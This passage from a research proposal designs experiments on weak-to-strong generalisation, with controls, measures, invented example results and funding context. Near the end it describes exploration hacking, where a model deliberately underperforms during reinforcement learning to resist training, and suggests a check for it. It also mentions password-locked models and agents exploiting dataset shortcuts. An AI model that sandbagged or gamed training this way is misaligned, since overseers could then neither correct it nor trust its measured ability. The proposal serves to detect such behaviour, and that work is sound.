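Three students, three signals and two kinds of error make 18 combinations. Nine more runs should leave the supervisor's own errors unaltered, to test whether the artificial errors gave misleading results. Repeating all 27 runs three times with each of two student families would take 162 runs, plus the ceilings and controls. The reinforcement learning runs would use most of the compute. A team with less compute could start with the reasoning student, rewards and systematic errors, because this combination is most like the worrying real case.

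### Controls

Each control prevents a particular false conclusion:

| Control | How to run it | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Student before training | Use a well-tested prompt and as many attempts as the trained student gets | The supervisor taught the student something it could already do |
| Ceiling trained by the same method | Replace the supervisor's signal with correct labels, correct solutions or accurate rewards | Weak supervision caused a difference that really came from the training method |
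| Equal token budgets | Give every model the same limit, and repeat the test at several limits | The student reasons better than its supervisor, when it was only allowed to write more |
| Training on format alone | Train the student on its own finished solutions, whether right or wrong | The supervisor's answers helped, when the student only learned to finish and state an answer |
| Random rewards | Reward attempts by chance, as often as the supervisor accepts them | The supervisor's judgement helped, when any rewards would have done |
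| New problems | Invent problem types after the models' training data ended | The student worked out answers that it had really memorised |

Computer-written problems make the ceiling easier to set up, because the program can also write out correct working for the students to learn from.

Another useful comparison would be with a student trained without a supervisor. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes internal coherence maximisation, in which a model labels a set of statements as true or false without outside help. The model looks for labels that don't contradict one another and that it can predict from the rest of the set. The researchers trained one version of Claude 4 Sonnet without human supervision and another on human labels. Their average scores were similar, although the unsupervised version did worse in mathematics and code. If a student trained this way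 matched one trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the supervisor would have been unnecessary.

Researchers could also test the measures themselves using password-locked reasoning models, which AISI's agenda proposes studying. These models perform well only when the prompt contains a password. The researchers could lock the student's ability to solve certain uncheckable problems, then see whether weak supervision restores it without the password. They would know the ability was already there, so any success should show up as elicitation. If the measures pointed to a new ability instead, the researchers couldn't trust them in the main study.

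### What to measure

The main measure is PGR in each band, reported with the accuracies used to calculate it. With 1,000 test problems per band, each accuracy has a standard error of at most about 1.6 percentage points.

To measure copying, the researchers would count how often the student gives the same wrong answer as the supervisor on new problems, then subtract how often it gave that answer before training. When the answer could be any number up to 900, a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The systematic errors make copying even easier to measure, because the program can calculate the answer that results from ignoring the last condition.

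Comparing pass@k before and after training helps to separate elicitation from new ability, but with 256 attempts, some correct answers would be lucky guesses. The researchers could therefore ask for intermediate results. In the example, 128 three-digit numbers are divisible by 7, ten of these have digits that add up to 15, and five of those are even. An attempt would be marked correct only if all three counts were right. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* similarly scores intermediate steps as well as final answers. The direct student writes no steps, so the researchers would have to compare the probability it gives to the correct answer with the probability of guessing it at random.

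Researchers could use the same intermediate results to test faithfulness, by changing one halfway through a chain and letting the student continue. If the final answer stayed the same and the student never mentioned the change, the written steps probably weren't producing the answer. The answer could also stay the same because the student corrected the change, so someone would have to read a sample of the chains to tell these cases apart.

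### Deciding in advance what the results would mean

The researchers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before they train any students. These are possible rules:

| Conclusion | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Going beyond the supervisor | On uncheckable problems, the student's accuracy is at least five points above its supervisor's, its own before training, and that of every control |
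| Removing noise | The student has a lead of this size on solvable problems, but not on check-only or uncheckable ones |
| Elicitation | Before training, the student had already solved most of the newly solved problems at least once in 256 attempts |
| Imitation | On new problems, the student repeats its supervisor's wrong answers at least five points more often than it did before training |

A problem could count as newly solved if the student's success rate on it rose from below 10% to above 50%. With this many problems, differences of five points would rarely arise by chance, but the result should also hold in both student families.

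More than one conclusion can apply to the same student. For example, it could surpass its supervisor by using an ability it already had. If the student improves on check-only problems but not on uncheckable ones, a supervisor can train it to solve problems the supervisor can't, as long as the supervisor can recognise a good answer.

In these invented results for the uncheckable band, the supervisor scores 0%. The "best control" column shows the highest score from format training, random rewards or other training that doesn't use the supervisor's information.

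| Student, signal and errors | Before training | Best control | After weak training | Ceiling | PGR | Increase in copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, labels, random | 0% | 0% | 1% | 3% | 33% | 0 points |
| Chain, full solutions, systematic | 12% | 28% | 4% | 45% | 9% | 58 points |
| Chain, labels, random | 12% | 28% | 28% | 40% | 70% | 1 point |
| Reasoning, rewards, systematic | 22% | 24% | 42% | 56% | 75% | 3 points |

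The direct student's PGR of 33% means very little, because it solved ten problems and its ceiling model solved only 30. Even correct labels barely helped, so these problems probably need more steps than one pass allows. If this student also beat its supervisor and the controls by eight points on solvable problems, it would only have removed noise.

The chain-of-thought student that trained on full solutions also has a positive performance gap recovered (PGR), even though its accuracy fell from 12% before training to 4% afterwards. It is clearly imitating its supervisor, because it now repeats the supervisor's mistake on more than half of the problems the supervisor got wrong.

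The labels added nothing to the chain student's performance, even though its PGR after training on them was 70%, because the same student reached 28% without any information from the supervisor. Practice in finishing its solutions would explain the whole improvement.

The reasoning student is the only one in the table that may have gone beyond its supervisor. It finished 20 points above its starting score and 18 above its best control. The researchers would next check how many of the newly solved problems it could already solve before training. If it had solved 85% of them at least once in 256 attempts, the supervisor made rare successes common. If it had solved only 10%, new ability would be more likely, but the researchers should try better prompts and several thousand attempts before claiming that the student had gained one.

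The supervisor's judgements on these problems were no better than chance, so the improvement probably spread from problems that it could solve or check. To test this, the researchers could train another copy of the model without any rewards for problems the supervisor couldn't check. If that copy did better, the supervisor would have helped more by judging only what it understood.

### Problems that neither model has seen

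A program can generate new digit puzzles whose answers the models can't have memorised, but the models may still have memorised the method, because they will have trained on thousands of similar puzzles. Problems based on invented rules, such as a new programming language, are better for ruling this out. But if the rules are too strange, the ceiling model will fail too and the test will be uninformative. Developers don't always disclose when a model's training data ended, so it is safest to write the problems after the models have been released.

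Students may also find shortcuts instead of solving the problems. Wen and colleagues tried hard to prevent this. In their coding test, for example, they made half of the solutions correct at every level of difficulty, so that difficulty couldn't reveal the label, and they collected solutions from several models. The AI agents searching for better methods still worked out which solutions came from the same model and which group was more often right. Such shortcuts also worked on separate test problems meant to differ from the training data, so those tests didn't expose them. A safer approach is to keep one whole family of problems secret until the researchers have settled on their methods.

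Removing every distraction from an experiment would make methods look better than they are. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that the usual datasets have this problem because they are too clean. They took pairs of correct and incorrect mathematics solutions and added an irrelevant feature to one solution in each pair, such as extra punctuation or a character who agreed with the solution. Performance fell most when the model noticed the feature easily. In another test, the statements differed in both accuracy and political leaning. Most methods picked out the political leaning even when the model was prompted to judge accuracy.

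Canavan and colleagues also tried unbalanced training sets, including one in which 99% of the computer commands were safe and one in which all were. They tested methods that learn from easy labelled examples and methods that use no labels, and none did reliably well on any of the challenges. Imbalance would be unavoidable in the proposed study, because nearly all of the supervisor's labels for uncheckable problems would be wrong.

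None of these methods let the model reason before it judged a statement, so it isn't clear that reasoning models would have the same weaknesses. The researchers could test this by adding a named expert who endorses a wrong answer to some of the problems. A student's chain of thought might lead it to dismiss the expert's opinion as irrelevant, or to rationalise the wrong answer.

### People or models as supervisors

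Anthropic describes the weak model in its experiments as a stand-in for humans. This is convenient because a small model can attempt each problem hundreds of times, with no fatigue or memory of earlier attempts, and can label as much training data as the researchers need. But it may fail for reasons that people don't, such as losing track of the question or writing an unreadable answer. Burns and colleagues also warned that a student that outperforms a small model might still copy a person.

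The best compromise would probably be to use models for the full design and people for a small part of it. If 30 people each spent three minutes on each of 100 problems, they would produce 3,000 labels in a total of 150 hours. That is enough to train a student on labels and to estimate how often people solve each type of problem, but not to give anyone 256 attempts at the same problem. Rewards would be much harder to collect, because people would have to judge new attempts throughout training.

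"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" suggested a similar check, with third-grade children supervising the strongest models available. Children would make real human mistakes, but they might not understand the longer problems at all. Adults working under time pressure would be easier to recruit, but rushed people make different mistakes from people who don't understand the subject.

Researchers could also use the human answers to make the model supervisor more realistic. They could sort people's wrong solutions by kind of mistake, then fine-tune the small model to make each kind as often as people do. If students copied this supervisor's mistakes more than those of an unaltered supervisor with the same accuracy, results from ordinary small models would be too optimistic about human supervision.

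Tasks on which models already outperform people would allow a more direct test. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes one, guessing an author's gender from a writing sample. Models are much better at this than people, so the human supervisors are truly weaker than the student, and the researchers know the right answers. The paper's unsupervised method did significantly better than training on human labels. However, the task asks for a single label and needs little step-by-step reasoning, so it would complement the mathematics problems.

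### Long tasks without a single answer

AISI's example of a long task is giving advice on the design of an experiment. Nobody can tell how good the advice was until the experiment has run, and several designs may be reasonable, so there is no answer key or simple accuracy score for training or testing.

One option is a simulated laboratory, where a program would create imaginary chemicals with hidden rules about how they react. The student would have 30 experiments to find a mixture with a certain property. The supervisor would reward plans it rated as sensible, without access to the hidden rules. The researchers could then run each plan and score it by how close the final mixture came to the target. Many different plans could score highly. PGR would be calculated as before, with average scores in place of accuracy. The ceiling model would train on the simulation's results instead of the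 supervisor's ratings.

This approach is limited because a simulation has rules that somebody was able to write down. Real experiments would be a better but slower test. Researchers could collect studies whose results came out after the student's training data ended, give the student several possible designs for each study, and ask which would work. The supervisor would train the student using its own judgement, and researchers would check the student's answers against the published results. But published results cover only the designs that somebody tried, and successful experiments are more likely to be published.

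Consistency is another possible source of information when there is no answer key. AISI notes that checking consistency has worked for short problems, where each question has obvious variants whose answers must agree. For a long task, the model would have to find the relevant questions itself. AISI also notes that nobody knows whether agreement on a limited set of questions is enough to make all of a model's answers consistent.

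Some questions may have no answer that the student could know, and the student should be unsure about those. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgements. A good method would produce high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the political judgements. Weak-to-strong experiments on long tasks should include such questions, because a student that answers everything confidently could mislead a supervisor who can't check its answers.

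Long tasks also make it harder to tell whether a student is performing as well as it can. AISI is concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids giving its best answers during reinforcement learning so that training won't change its behaviour. As one check, it suggests sampling a trusted model many times and using the best result as a rough lower limit on what the student should be able to find through training. If a much more capable student fell short of that limit in the simulated laboratory, the researchers would have reason to suspect it was deliberately underperforming.

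### Work that covers part of the design

Several studies cover parts of the design. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* trains students on a weaker model's full solutions, and *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* tests reinforcement learning with wrong answers. Wen and colleagues have released their code, data and baselines for training on weak labels, which other researchers could extend to students that write a chain of thought. No published study seems to compare all three signals on problems sorted by what the supervisor can solve and check.

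One reason may be that few people work on the subject. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 2 to 20 full-time researchers work on weak-to-strong generalisation.

AISI has funded related work through the Alignment Project, an international fund it set up in 2025. AISI reported in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications and that total funding reached £27 million. Of the three projects described there, LawZero's "Scientist AI" comes closest to this design. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language to make the reasoning easier to inspect. The project could help show what a checker needs to follow a more capable model, but AISI doesn't describe it as a test of whether a student can surpass a weak supervisor. Some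 of the 57 projects not described in the announcement may be closer.

The fund's grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and it can provide computing power, which would help with the reinforcement learning runs. However, AISI had closed applications by August 2026. It said on the Alignment Project's website that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year but expected to offer other academic grants.
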